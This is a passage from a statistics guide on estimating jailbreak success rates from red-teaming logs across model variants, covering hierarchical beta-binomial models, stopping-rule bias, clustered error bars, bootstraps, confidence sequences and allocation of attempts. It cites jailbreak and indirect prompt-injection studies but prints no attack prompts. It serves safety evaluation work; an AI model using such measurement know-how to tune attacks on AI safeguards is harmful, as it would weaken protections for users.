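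It is often easier to have a person read every flagged response. A judge with a 0.5% error rate would produce about five false successes in 1,000 attempts on a safe model, and a person could read those in a few minutes. Claude Fable 5.1's five successes in 7,124 runs are few enough to check individually, and a judge with a false positive rate of 0.07% could have produced them all. Such checks have affected published results. According to the online profile *Gray Swan*, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark before Anthropic published its figures for Claude Mythos Preview.

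If a false flag ended a session, removing the flag does not restore the attempts the tester would have made next. The analyst should treat the session as if the tester had quit at that point without a success. This kind of dropout is usually less worrying than discouragement, because the session ended due to the judge's mistake rather than the tester's prospects of success.

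## Using a hierarchical model instead of weights

A hierarchical model treats the variants' jailbreak rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution along with each variant's own rate. The estimate for a variant with few attempts therefore relies partly on results from the other variants. Such a model can also remove the need to correct for a stopping rule, provided that testers decide whether to continue based only on the logged results. Human testers often also rely on information that isn't in the log.

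### The beta-binomial model

The simplest version assumes that each variant's true rate $p_i$ comes from a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Given $p_i$, the number of successes in $n_i$ attempts is binomial. Averaging over the possible values of $p_i$ gives the likelihood

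$P(x_i \mid n_i, \alpha, \beta) = \dbinom{n_i}{x_i}\dfrac{B(\alpha+x_i,\ \beta+n_i-x_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$

where $B$ is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. The analyst multiplies these likelihoods over the variants and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. For A to D the best values are about 0.91 and 4.76, which imply an average jailbreak rate of 16.1%. The estimate for each variant is then

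$\hat p_i = \dfrac{\alpha + x_i}{\alpha+\beta+n_i}$

as if testers had made 5.67 extra attempts on every variant and 0.91 of them had succeeded. Suppose they also tried a fifth variant, E, five times and succeeded twice. E's observed rate is 40%, but its estimate is 2.91/10.67, or 27%. A's observed rate is also 40%, but because it comes from 50 attempts, A's estimate falls only to 37.6%. B, C and D hardly move. Statisticians call this pull towards the common mean shrinkage.

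Four variants provide little information about the common distribution. The standard error of $\alpha$ is about 0.6 and that of $\beta$ is nearly 4, so E's estimate is less certain than the formula suggests. The formula also treats all attempts on a variant as independent. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially when the models act as agents. If D's thousand attempts came from a handful of testers, the hierarchical model needs another level for testers or sessions.

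### When the stopping rule can be ignored

The probability of a whole log is a product of two kinds of factors. One is the probability that testers made each choice, such as continuing with variant C, given everything recorded so far. The other is the probability of each result. If testers' choices depend only on the log, the first kind does not involve the true rates, so

probability of the log = (factor for testers' choices) × $\prod_i p_i^{x_i}(1-p_i)^{n_i-x_i}$

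The testers' choices about when to stop multiply the likelihood by a constant, which doesn't affect the estimates. For example, if variant D's jailbreak rate is $p$, the probability of twenty successes in 1,000 attempts is $\binom{1000}{20}p^{20}(1-p)^{980}$ if the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance, and $\binom{999}{19}p^{20}(1-p)^{980}$ if they stopped at the twentieth success. The second is one-fiftieth of the first for every value of $p$, so both rules lead to the same estimate.

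This is compatible with the earlier finding that stopping rules bias $x_i/n_i$, because the two results average over different things. Calculating bias means fixing the true rate and averaging the estimate over imagined repeats of the campaign, while a Bayesian analysis fixes the log and averages over the true rates that could have produced it.

The earlier two-stage rule shows how this works. Red-teamers make 20 attempts on every variant, then 180 more on any variant where none of the first 20 succeeded. Suppose the variants' true rates follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 49, which has a mean of 2%, and the analyst knows this distribution.

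| True rate | Average observed rate | Average beta-binomial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| All variants (average 2%) | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The observed rate is too high in every row. The beta-binomial estimate is also biased, and badly for a variant with a true rate of 10%. It is too high for resistant variants and too low for vulnerable ones, but these errors cancel exactly over the whole population. They would not cancel if the assumed distribution were wrong.

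The reduction in bias therefore comes from the common distribution, because without that distribution the maximum-likelihood estimate is still $x_i/n_i$, with all the bias calculated earlier.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same argument to justify a beta-binomial fit when software uses earlier outcomes to choose which problem to attempt next. They assume that every attempt on a problem has the same chance of success, independently of earlier attempts. They note that this excludes adaptive jailbreak prompting, in which each prompt builds on the response to the last. Most human red-teaming is adaptive. They also show that, as attempts accumulate on every problem, the estimate converges to a fixed value, which may differ from the truth if a Beta distribution fits the problems' success rates poorly.

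### When testers know more than the log records

The argument fails if testers act on information about vulnerability that is missing from the log. Planners may know which variant had extra safety training, and testers may compare notes. Testers also read the responses, and might keep going after a hesitant refusal that the log records only as a failure. In each case, the choices depend on $p_i$ even after accounting for the recorded results, so $n_i$ contains information about $p_i$ that the hierarchical model does not use.

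Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine trials that compared different sets of treatments. *A comparison of arm‐based and contrast‐based models for network meta‐analysis* warns of bias if researchers choose the number of patients on a treatment according to the results they expect, and suggests that methods for informative cluster size may help.

The error can be large. Suppose half of a large set of variants are weak, with a true jailbreak rate of 40%, and half are strong, with a true rate of 2%, so the average is 21%. Planners who know roughly which variants are weak make 5 attempts on each weak variant and 100 on each strong one. Even if the analyst uses a Beta distribution with the correct mean and spread, the estimates average 32.1% for the weak variants and 2.7% for the strong ones, or 17.4% overall. The model pulls the weak variants' estimates down because they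 have few attempts, even though having few attempts in this campaign suggests that a variant is weak. Adding more variants would not reduce the error. If planners had assigned the same budgets at random, the estimates would average 21%. The equal-variant rate would average 21% under either plan.

Seaman and colleagues report that when a hierarchical model ignores informative cluster size, the estimated effects of explanatory variables usually have little bias if clusters differ only in their overall level. But this does not extend to the intercept, the model's baseline level, which is the only coefficient in the model when the analyst wants just an overall jailbreak rate.

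Medical researchers seldom check whether cluster size is informative. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found 37 trials whose main analysis was unbiased only if cluster size was uninformative, and just one added an analysis that did not need this assumption.

### Modelling attempts and outcomes together

The best repair is to put the missing information into the data. If planners rate each variant's expected vulnerability before testing and the model includes those ratings, the allocation again depends only on recorded information. If they wrote down only their budgets, the budgets can stand in for the ratings:

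$\text{logit}(p_i) = a + b\log m_i + u_i$

Here the logit is the log-odds of success, $m_i$ is the number of attempts planned for variant $i$, and $u_i$ is the variation the plan does not explain. A negative $b$ means planners assigned more attempts to resistant variants.

The predictor should be the planned number of attempts rather than the final number. When testers stop on successes, the final number depends partly on luck, and using it as a predictor would treat that luck as real vulnerability. With the planned number, the analysis still doesn't need to adjust for extra attempts that testers made in response to logged results.

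The answer can be very sensitive to the shape of this relationship. If the attempt counts for A to D were planned budgets, a straight line through their log-odds would predict a plausible rate of 11% for a variant with 200 planned attempts, but 90% for a variant with five, like E. No data on A to D can show whether the line continues that far, because none of them had fewer than 50 attempts. Kahan and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to specify the right functional form when modelling outcomes on cluster size in medical trials, and they prefer to compare the two averages directly.

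Another approach is to model attempts and outcomes as two results of a shared latent term $u$, a hidden quantity such as the variant's vulnerability. *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling* gives the general form, which without explanatory variables is

$P(x_i, n_i) = \displaystyle\int P(n_i \mid u)\,P(x_i \mid n_i, u)\,f(u)\,du$

The estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of clusters grows, if the model for cluster size, the model for outcomes and the distribution of $u$ are all correct.

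Cluster size is usually modeled with a Poisson distribution, which suits the size of mouse litters much better than the number of attempts a red team plans. A Poisson count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32, so the model would treat D's attempt count as a measurement accurate to about 3%. D's twenty successes determine its success rate only to within about 22%. If the same latent term drove both the attempt count and the success rate, the number of attempts planned for D could influence its estimated vulnerability far more than the attack results did. Adding independent variation to the attempt counts would fix this, but four variants are too few to estimate how much to add.

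*Modeling of correlated data with informative cluster sizes* reports a more encouraging result for joint models. A wrong model for cluster size did little harm to tests of an explanatory variable, as long as that variable's effect did not vary between clusters. That might reassure a red team testing whether a filter works, but it doesn't show that an estimate of the overall jailbreak rate would be accurate.

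Someone comparing types of attack may not need to model how attempts were allocated. Conditional likelihood compares attempts only with others on the same variant, treating the variant's total number of successes as given. This removes $p_i$ from the calculation, so the estimated effect of writing a prompt in code, for instance, doesn't depend on whether planners gave more attempts to resistant variants. However, the method cannot estimate the jailbreak rate itself.

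### Predicting success after many attempts

Researchers have already applied the beta-binomial model to jailbreaks, mostly to predict what would happen with far more attempts than they can afford. In this work the clusters are usually harmful requests put to a single model. Once the analyst has fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the predicted share of requests that attackers break within $k$ attempts is

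$1 - \dfrac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$

Applying this method to variants A to D instead of requests gives a jailbreak rate of 64.5% within ten attempts, close to the 62.3% found earlier by counting combinations. It also gives an estimate for 200 attempts (96.8%), which counting combinations can't do because A received only 50.

Kazdan and colleagues tested such predictions on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering jailbreaks, mathematics and programming. In one comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, fewer than 100 per problem on average, to predict the success rate within up to 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate, and for some models their average squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. A common alternative, extending a straight line on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above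 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which calculates each problem's observed rate and then fits a Beta distribution to those rates, consistently predicted rates that were too low for large numbers of attempts.

They also ran a test on 64 artificial problems with an average of four attempts each. With equal attempts on every problem, the typical error was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial method and 17 points for the earlier one. This test favoured the new method because the true success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a Beta distribution.

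Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a simpler formula for large numbers of attempts. Their method, SABER, starts from the result that the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If the analyst has measured success within $n$ attempts, the prediction for $N$ is

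success within $N$ ≈ $1 - (1 - \text{success within } n)\left(\dfrac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$

For example, if attackers break 70% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 85% within 1,000. A small $\alpha$ means many requests have success rates near zero, so the share broken rises slowly with further attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions of success within 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which put each request's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by an average of 12.04 points. It does badly because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's largest error was about six points, a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure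 of 88.6%.

They also tested unequal effort by giving each request a random number of attempts. Predictions became less accurate but still beat the baseline easily. For example, with an average of 50 attempts per request, the method predicted a 78.3% success rate within 200 attempts for one attack. The true rate was 83.3%, and the baseline predicted 63.3%. However, because the budgets were random, the number of attempts on a request was unrelated to its vulnerability. The test therefore shows that the method can handle uneven data, but it doesn't show whether the method still works when testers choose where to spend their effort.

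These results also depend on having many clusters. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. A campaign with four variants would have only four clusters. If testers pursued enough requests within each variant, an analyst would usually do better to fit the model to the requests in each variant separately and then average the estimates across variants.

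### Models from government evaluators

The UK government's AI Security Institute has released software for hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the coding and reasoning accuracies.

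This is the same problem as the gap between the pooled and equal-variant rates, and the hierarchical model moves the estimate in the same direction as equal weights do. But HiBayES uses a normal distribution of log-odds instead of a Beta distribution of rates, so its overall parameter is the average log-odds rather than the average rate. For A to D, a variant with average log-odds has a rate of 10.4%, well below the equal-variant rate of 16.75%. To estimate the average rate, the analyst has to convert each variant's log-odds to a rate before averaging.

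A red team should also be careful about copying the prior distributions, the assumptions a Bayesian model starts with, from the HiBayES example. One of them sets the standard deviation of the subjects' log-odds at roughly 0.1, while the standard deviation for A to D is about 1.5. With only twenty successes per variant, that prior would pull the four rates too close together. In the HiBayES example, the data from thousands of questions largely outweighed it.

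*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares a hierarchical model with plain averages, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, which published the work, explains that a well-specified hierarchical model gives similar estimates of accuracy with narrower error bars but requires more assumptions. It also estimates how difficult each question is, which can expose faulty questions. However, every language model gets the same questions in a benchmark, so the comparison doesn't cover testers who spend longer on some models than on others. Neither HiBayES nor NIST's summary explains how to handle attempt counts that depend on a model's vulnerability.

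### When the model and the weights should disagree

After fitting a hierarchical model, the analyst still has to choose which average to estimate. Weighting the beta-binomial estimates for A to D equally gives 16.1%, and weighting them by the earlier usage shares gives 4.8%. The observed rates gave 16.75% and 4.8%. The model makes almost no difference here because every variant had at least twenty successes.

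Shrinkage matters more once the campaign includes E, which had two successes in five attempts. The equal-variant rate for the five variants is 21.4% using observed rates and 18.4% using beta-binomial estimates based on the distribution fitted to A to D. Which figure is better depends on why E received only five attempts. If testers ran out of time, E's true rate is probably below 40%, and shrinkage is sensible. If planners gave E a small budget because they already knew it was easy to break, shrinkage moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

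The two approaches differ most when testers run many short sessions. Weighting sessions equally overestimates the jailbreak rate if each session stops at its first success. A likelihood that assumes the same success rate for all of those sessions gives the right answer in the long run, whatever the stopping rule. If testers differ in skill, the analyst can let the rate vary between them, so that weak testers don't dominate the estimate as they do the pooled rate. This estimate uses every attempt, whereas counting only first attempts discards most of the log. But it relies on the assumed distribution of skill, and on each tester's chance of success staying constant during a session.

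For a campaign with fixed budgets and a reasonable number of successes on each variant, weights are simpler and need fewer assumptions. A hierarchical model is more useful when many variants or testers have only a few attempts each and the log contains nearly everything that influenced which testers kept making attempts. If the initial budgets were based on beliefs about the variants and later attempts depended on results, the analyst can fit the model with the planned budgets as a predictor, then compare its estimate with the equal-variant rate from the planned attempts alone. A large gap would suggest that the model's assumed form, or information missing from the log, is strongly affecting its estimate.

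## Putting error bars on the rate

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers rarely publish attack success rates with error bars. In their example, 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, and they say the real uncertainty is probably greater. When a campaign covers several variants, the width of the error bar also depends on whether the analyst is describing those variants or generalising to others.

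### One rate, two standard errors

If A to D are the only variants of interest, a repeat of the campaign would give a different result only because individual attempts turned out differently. With fixed budgets and independent attempts, each variant's rate has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n_i$, so the standard error of the equal-variant rate is

$\dfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{\dfrac{0.4\times0.6}{50}+\dfrac{0.2\times0.8}{100}+\dfrac{0.05\times0.95}{400}+\dfrac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}} = 0.020$

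or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 12.8% to 20.7%.

If A to D are a sample from a wider family of models, a repeat of the campaign would test four different variants. The standard deviation of the four observed rates is 17.4 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a standard error of 8.7 points. We don't need to add the 2.0 points, because chance variation in the attempts already contributes to the spread of the observed rates.

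A standard deviation estimated from only four rates is also imprecise, so the analyst multiplies the standard error by 3.18, the value from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval becomes −10.9% to 44.4%. Negative rates are impossible, so in practice the interval only rules out a family average above about 44%. Working in log-odds keeps the interval between 0% and 100% (here, 1% to 58%), but it then describes a variant with average log-odds, not the average rate.

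Even unlimited attempts on each of the four variants would lower the standard error only from 8.7 points to about 8.5.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that you cannot tell from the data alone which standard error is right. The answer depends partly on whether the population of interest contains clusters missing from the sample. In one of their simulated datasets, the sample included all 100 clusters in the population. Adjusting for clustering raised the standard error of a treatment effect from 0.004 to 0.100, although the smaller figure was correct.

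In an intermediate case, a developer has $M$ variants and the team picks $K$ of them at random, which multiplies the variance from the choice of variants by $1-K/M$. With four variants out of eight, the standard error is about 6.3 points. None of these figures accounts for a developer picking unusual variants by hand.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Most statistical software offers cluster-robust standard errors, which work for pooled rates, weighted rates and regressions. For the pooled rate $\hat p$ from $N$ attempts, the basic formula is

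variance = $\dfrac{1}{N^2}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i-n_i\hat p)^2$

Each term compares a variant's successes with the number expected at the overall rate. Squaring the total difference for each variant, instead of squaring attempt by attempt, allows for any pattern of correlation within a variant. The formula still assumes that variants are independent.

Cluster-robust standard errors also need many clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few clusters, and that very unequal clusters also make inference unreliable. A large cluster pulls the overall rate towards its own, so its deviation from that rate looks smaller than it should.

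MacKinnon and colleagues describe three corrected versions. CV1, the most common, multiplies the variance by roughly $K/(K-1)$. CV2 and CV3 instead enlarge each cluster's deviation according to its influence on the estimate. CV3 is equivalent to a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Pooled rate (5.2%) | Equal-variant rate (16.75%) |
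|---|---|---|
| A to D only, independent attempts | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wider family, CV1 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Wider family, CV2 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Wider family, CV3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

The corrections give different error bars for the pooled rate because D supplies 64.5% of the attempts. Without D, the pooled rate would be 10.9%. The error bars match for the equal-variant rate because each variant has the same influence on it. MacKinnon and colleagues report that, in simulations, CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too conservative.

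A corrected standard error still needs the t multiplier. If the rates in the family followed a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the average of four rates would contain the true average only about 86% of the time. Real jailbreak rates are often skewed, with many low values and a few high ones, so even the t interval is approximate. Small-sample corrections are useful in larger studies too, and Kahan and colleagues used one in their reanalysis of a trial with 31 clusters.

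### Choosing what to resample

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the log with replacement and recalculating the rate for each one. The analyst should decide what kind of repeat campaign the claim is about, then resample whatever would be different in that campaign.

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| The same testers attack A to D again | Attempts, within each tester and variant |
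| Similar testers attack A to D | Testers, each with all of their attempts |
| The same testers attack other variants in the family | Variants, each with all of its attempts |
| Similar testers attack other variants in the family | Testers and variants |

A developer reporting on four named releases will usually want the second row, because readers care about attackers in general rather than the particular testers the developer hired. If some resamples of testers leave a variant with no attempts, too few people attacked that variant to support the claim.

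Resampling variants is still limited by having only four of them. The analyst can draw only 35 different sets of four from A to D with replacement, and the bootstrap standard error is 7.5 points instead of 8.7. The middle 95% of the resampled averages runs from 3.5% to 31.3%, a range about half as wide as the t interval. For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely using a more elaborate method, the wild cluster bootstrap. Its usual form randomly flips the signs of each cluster's residuals together, but four clusters allow only 16 sign patterns, too few for a test at the 5% level.

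The method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples both testers and variants. It draws a set of testers and, independently, a set of variants, then keeps the drawn testers' attempts on the drawn variants. If one tester is drawn twice and one variant three times, each of that tester's attempts on that variant counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains. No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), this one usually overstates the variance slightly, even when many tester-variant pairs have no attempts, as in most campaigns.

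When outcomes are correlated within both variants and testers, the analyst adds the cluster-robust variance by variant to the variance by tester, then subtracts the variance by combination of the two, which would otherwise be counted twice.

### Correlated attempts and prolific testers

Attempts on the same variant can also be correlated because they come from one tester, one session or one prompt template. Suppose the log contains equal groups of $m$ attempts, and any two attempts in a group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the success rate is then larger than for independent attempts by the design effect,

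design effect = $1+(m-1)\rho$

Kaur applies this to safety benchmarks, whose designers often write many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

The analyst has to estimate the correlation from the data because it varies widely. On the three question-answering tests that Miller examined, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for model evaluations, can do the calculation, but the analyst still has to define the clusters.

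When groups are unequal, the average group size is too small a value for $m$. The correct $m$ for a pooled rate is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of attempts, which is the group size averaged over attempts rather than over groups. If one tester makes 901 attempts and 99 others make one each, the average group size is 10, but the correct $m$ is about 812.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows how much this can matter, since 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives a success rate of 4.82% for attacks on agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The binomial formula gives an interval of that width for about 90,000 independent attempts.

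If the same 50 people made 88% of those attempts in equal shares, the correct $m$ is about 1,400. A correlation of only 0.01 would then make the design effect 15 and widen the interval to between 4.3% and 5.4%. This correlation is an assumption, but a modest one, since it means that testers' success rates have a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

There is direct evidence that individual testers repeated themselves. The largest group of near-identical successful attacks in the competition's benchmark contained 63 submissions, all from one person. The organisers removed only exact duplicates. The paper suggests evaluating each attack several times and bootstrapping the results, which would capture randomness in the models' responses but not differences between testers.

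Kaur goes further and counts an adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each attempt on the last, as a single trial however many attempts it contains. This is right for estimating how often such a campaign finds a jailbreak, but too strict for estimating the success rate per attempt, since a tester's hundredth attempt usually provides some new information. Resampling testers gives more accurate error bars than either extreme if there are enough testers.

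Correlation can make comparisons more precise, however. If the same testers attack two variants, a skilled group will raise both rates, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Miller gives the formula

SE of difference = $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$

where $r$ is the correlation between the paired scores. If both standard errors are 2 points and $r$ is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, compared with 2.8 if the analyst ignores the pairing.

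### Variants with few attempts

The precision of the equal-variant rate depends mostly on the variants with the fewest attempts. Adding variant E, which had two successes in five attempts, raises the standard error for the named variants from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points, and E accounts for 88% of the resulting variance.

The normal approximation also breaks down for such variants. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for samples smaller than a few hundred. For E, the approximation gives an interval of −3% to 83%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly, runs from 5% to 85%.

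One remedy is to combine E with a similar variant. If E is the same model as A under another name, the analyst can use their combined rate, 22 successes in 55 attempts, for both. The overall rate remains 21.4%, and its standard error falls to 2.8 points. But if E's true rate were 20% and A's 40%, combining them would bias the overall rate by about three points, and a significance test with five attempts on E would probably miss the difference. The analyst should therefore decide whether to combine them before seeing the results, based on what they know about the two variants. Another remedy is to shrink E's rate towards the others, which is defensible when E received few attempts for reasons unrelated to its vulnerability.

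### Variants with no successes

If no attempt on a variant succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The variant then adds nothing to the error bar, although its true rate is unknown. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time, by solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$:

| Result | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
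| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 attempts, $3/n$ is a good approximation to the upper limit. In an average over five variants, a variant with no successes in five attempts could make the true average as much as nine percentage points higher than the estimate, compared with less than a tenth of a point for a variant with none in 1,000. The same limits hold if testers planned to stop at the first success or after $n$ failures, whichever came first, because there is only one way to fail $n$ times in a row.

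Correlation between attempts makes these limits much looser. Suppose one tester made all 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. A beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for clustered data, raises the upper limit on the average tester's rate from 5.8% to about 17%. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent attempts.

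Kaur mainly asks how much a clean result can prove. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a benchmark needs 299 independent prompts to have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and if the rate is 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, so it barely distinguishes the two.

A clean result also depends on the testers' ability. Kaur compares two hypothetical campaigns that would each break 90% of unsafe models. The first would break only 10% of acceptably safe models, so a failure to break a model cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. The second would break 85% of the safe models, so a failure cuts those odds by only a third. To measure these rates, a team needs reference models whose vulnerability it already knows.

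### When results decided when to stop

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true rate 95% of the time only if the number of attempts did not depend on the results. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about evaluators who check the uncertainty after each query and stop once they are satisfied. Each check adds another chance that the interval will miss the true rate. If a team makes ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses is about 19%. A team that stops when the interval first excludes some threshold is likely to stop at one of those misses.

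Some stopping rules have little effect on the interval. If testers stopped at the twentieth success on D, using the correct distribution changes D's exact interval of 1.2% to 3.1% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The problem is more serious when nobody wrote the rule down, or when the team stopped because the interval looked convincing.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. The team can therefore check as often as it likes and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops versions that narrow towards zero width as data accumulate.

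*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the allowed 5% error among all possible sample sizes. After $n$ attempts, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

$\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$, with $\delta_n=\dfrac{6\times0.05}{\pi^2n^2}$

At 1,000 attempts this is 9.5 percentage points. If the sample size were fixed in advance, 0.05 would replace $\delta_n$ and the interval would extend 4.3 points. Being able to stop at any time therefore makes the interval 2.2 times as wide.

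Better constructions widen the interval less. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares the best possible widths, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$ for a fixed sample and $\sqrt{(\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln\ln n)/n}$ for a confidence sequence, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error. Ignoring constants, at the 5% level the sequence is about 28% wider at 1,000 attempts and 37% wider at a million. A variant like D, with a 2% success rate, also needs a construction that accounts for its small variance, because an interval of 9.5 points either side would be useless.

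Averaging over variants widens the interval further. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* shows that, in a simple symmetric case, keeping a separate confidence sequence for each of $J$ equally weighted groups makes the overall interval at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as a single sequence for the average, or at least twice as wide for four variants. The single sequence requires the team to choose the variant for each attempt at random with known probabilities, so it can't be used on a log in which testers chose freely.

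A confidence sequence corrects the interval's coverage, but the observed rate at its centre is still biased. It is also valid only if each new observation has the same expected success rate, whatever happened before. That condition fails if testers improve, or if one skilled person makes the next thousand attempts. If testers arrive in no particular order, the team can record one result per tester, such as whether they succeeded within ten attempts, and build the sequence from those results.

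A Bayesian interval does not need widening when the decision to stop depended only on recorded results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this approach for model evaluations but warns that adaptive selection of test items, or changes in the model during testing, may invalidate it. A Bayesian interval is also not guaranteed to contain the true rate in a fixed share of repeated campaigns, so a team that needs that guarantee has to use the wider interval.

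## Planning and reporting a campaign

Most of the corrections so far apply after a campaign has ended. A team that decides before testing which jailbreak rate it wants to estimate can avoid many of them, and will often get a more precise result from the same number of attempts.

### The best allocation depends on the target

Suppose a team has 1,550 attempts to divide among variants A to D and will average their rates with weights $w_i$. With fixed budgets and independent attempts, the variance of the overall rate is the sum of $w_i^2p_i(1-p_i)/n_i$. Moving attempts from one variant to another can reduce this sum until one more attempt would help equally everywhere, which happens when

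$n_i \propto w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the same rule for surveys, where each group's weight is its size. The equal-variant rate weights all variants equally, so the team should make about 609 attempts on A, 497 on B, 271 on C and 174 on D. Variants with rates near 50% get the most attempts because their results vary the most.

The same square-root rule works for other targets once the analyst knows how uncertain each variant's estimate is. For success within $k$ attempts, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best allocation in large samples is

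$n_i \propto \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)^{2k-1}}$

At $k=100$, this puts 93% of the attempts on D, 7% on C and practically none on A or B. A hundred attempts are almost certain to break A and B, so there is little left to learn about them.

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for four allocations. The last column gives the standard error of the plain average of the variants' success rates within 100 attempts, assuming that success on A is certain.

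| Attempts on A, B, C, D | Equal-variant rate | Usage-weighted rate | Success within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 400, 1,000 (the example) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Equal split | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 609, 497, 271, 174 (best for equal-variant) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 83, 271, 368, 828 (best for usage-weighted) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The example campaign tested D heavily, which was a poor way to estimate the equal-variant rate but close to ideal for the usage-weighted rate and good for success within 100 attempts. No allocation of attempts is best for estimating the pooled rate, because changing the allocation changes the rate itself.

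Kazdan and colleagues' formula needs some caution in small campaigns. It would give C only 104 attempts, which is too few for the large-sample approximation. The standard error for success within 100 attempts would be 2.2 points. Making 100 attempts each on A and B, 225 on C and 1,125 on D lowers that standard error to 1.5 points.

Nobody knows the true rates in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues always make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far. This rule would produce nearly equal numbers of successes for A to D, as in the running example. In the artificial test described earlier, it lowered the typical error from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points, but Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to isolate the benefit on real data.

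The best allocation depends on the decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that Neyman allocation can neglect the prompts that most delay a developer's decision about an update.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A team could make a few pilot attempts on every variant, estimate the rates, and allocate the remaining attempts by the square-root rule. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes this two-step procedure for repeated questions to a language model. But a variant with no successes in the pilot has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets no further attempts. With a pilot of 20 attempts per variant, this would happen to variant D two times out of three.

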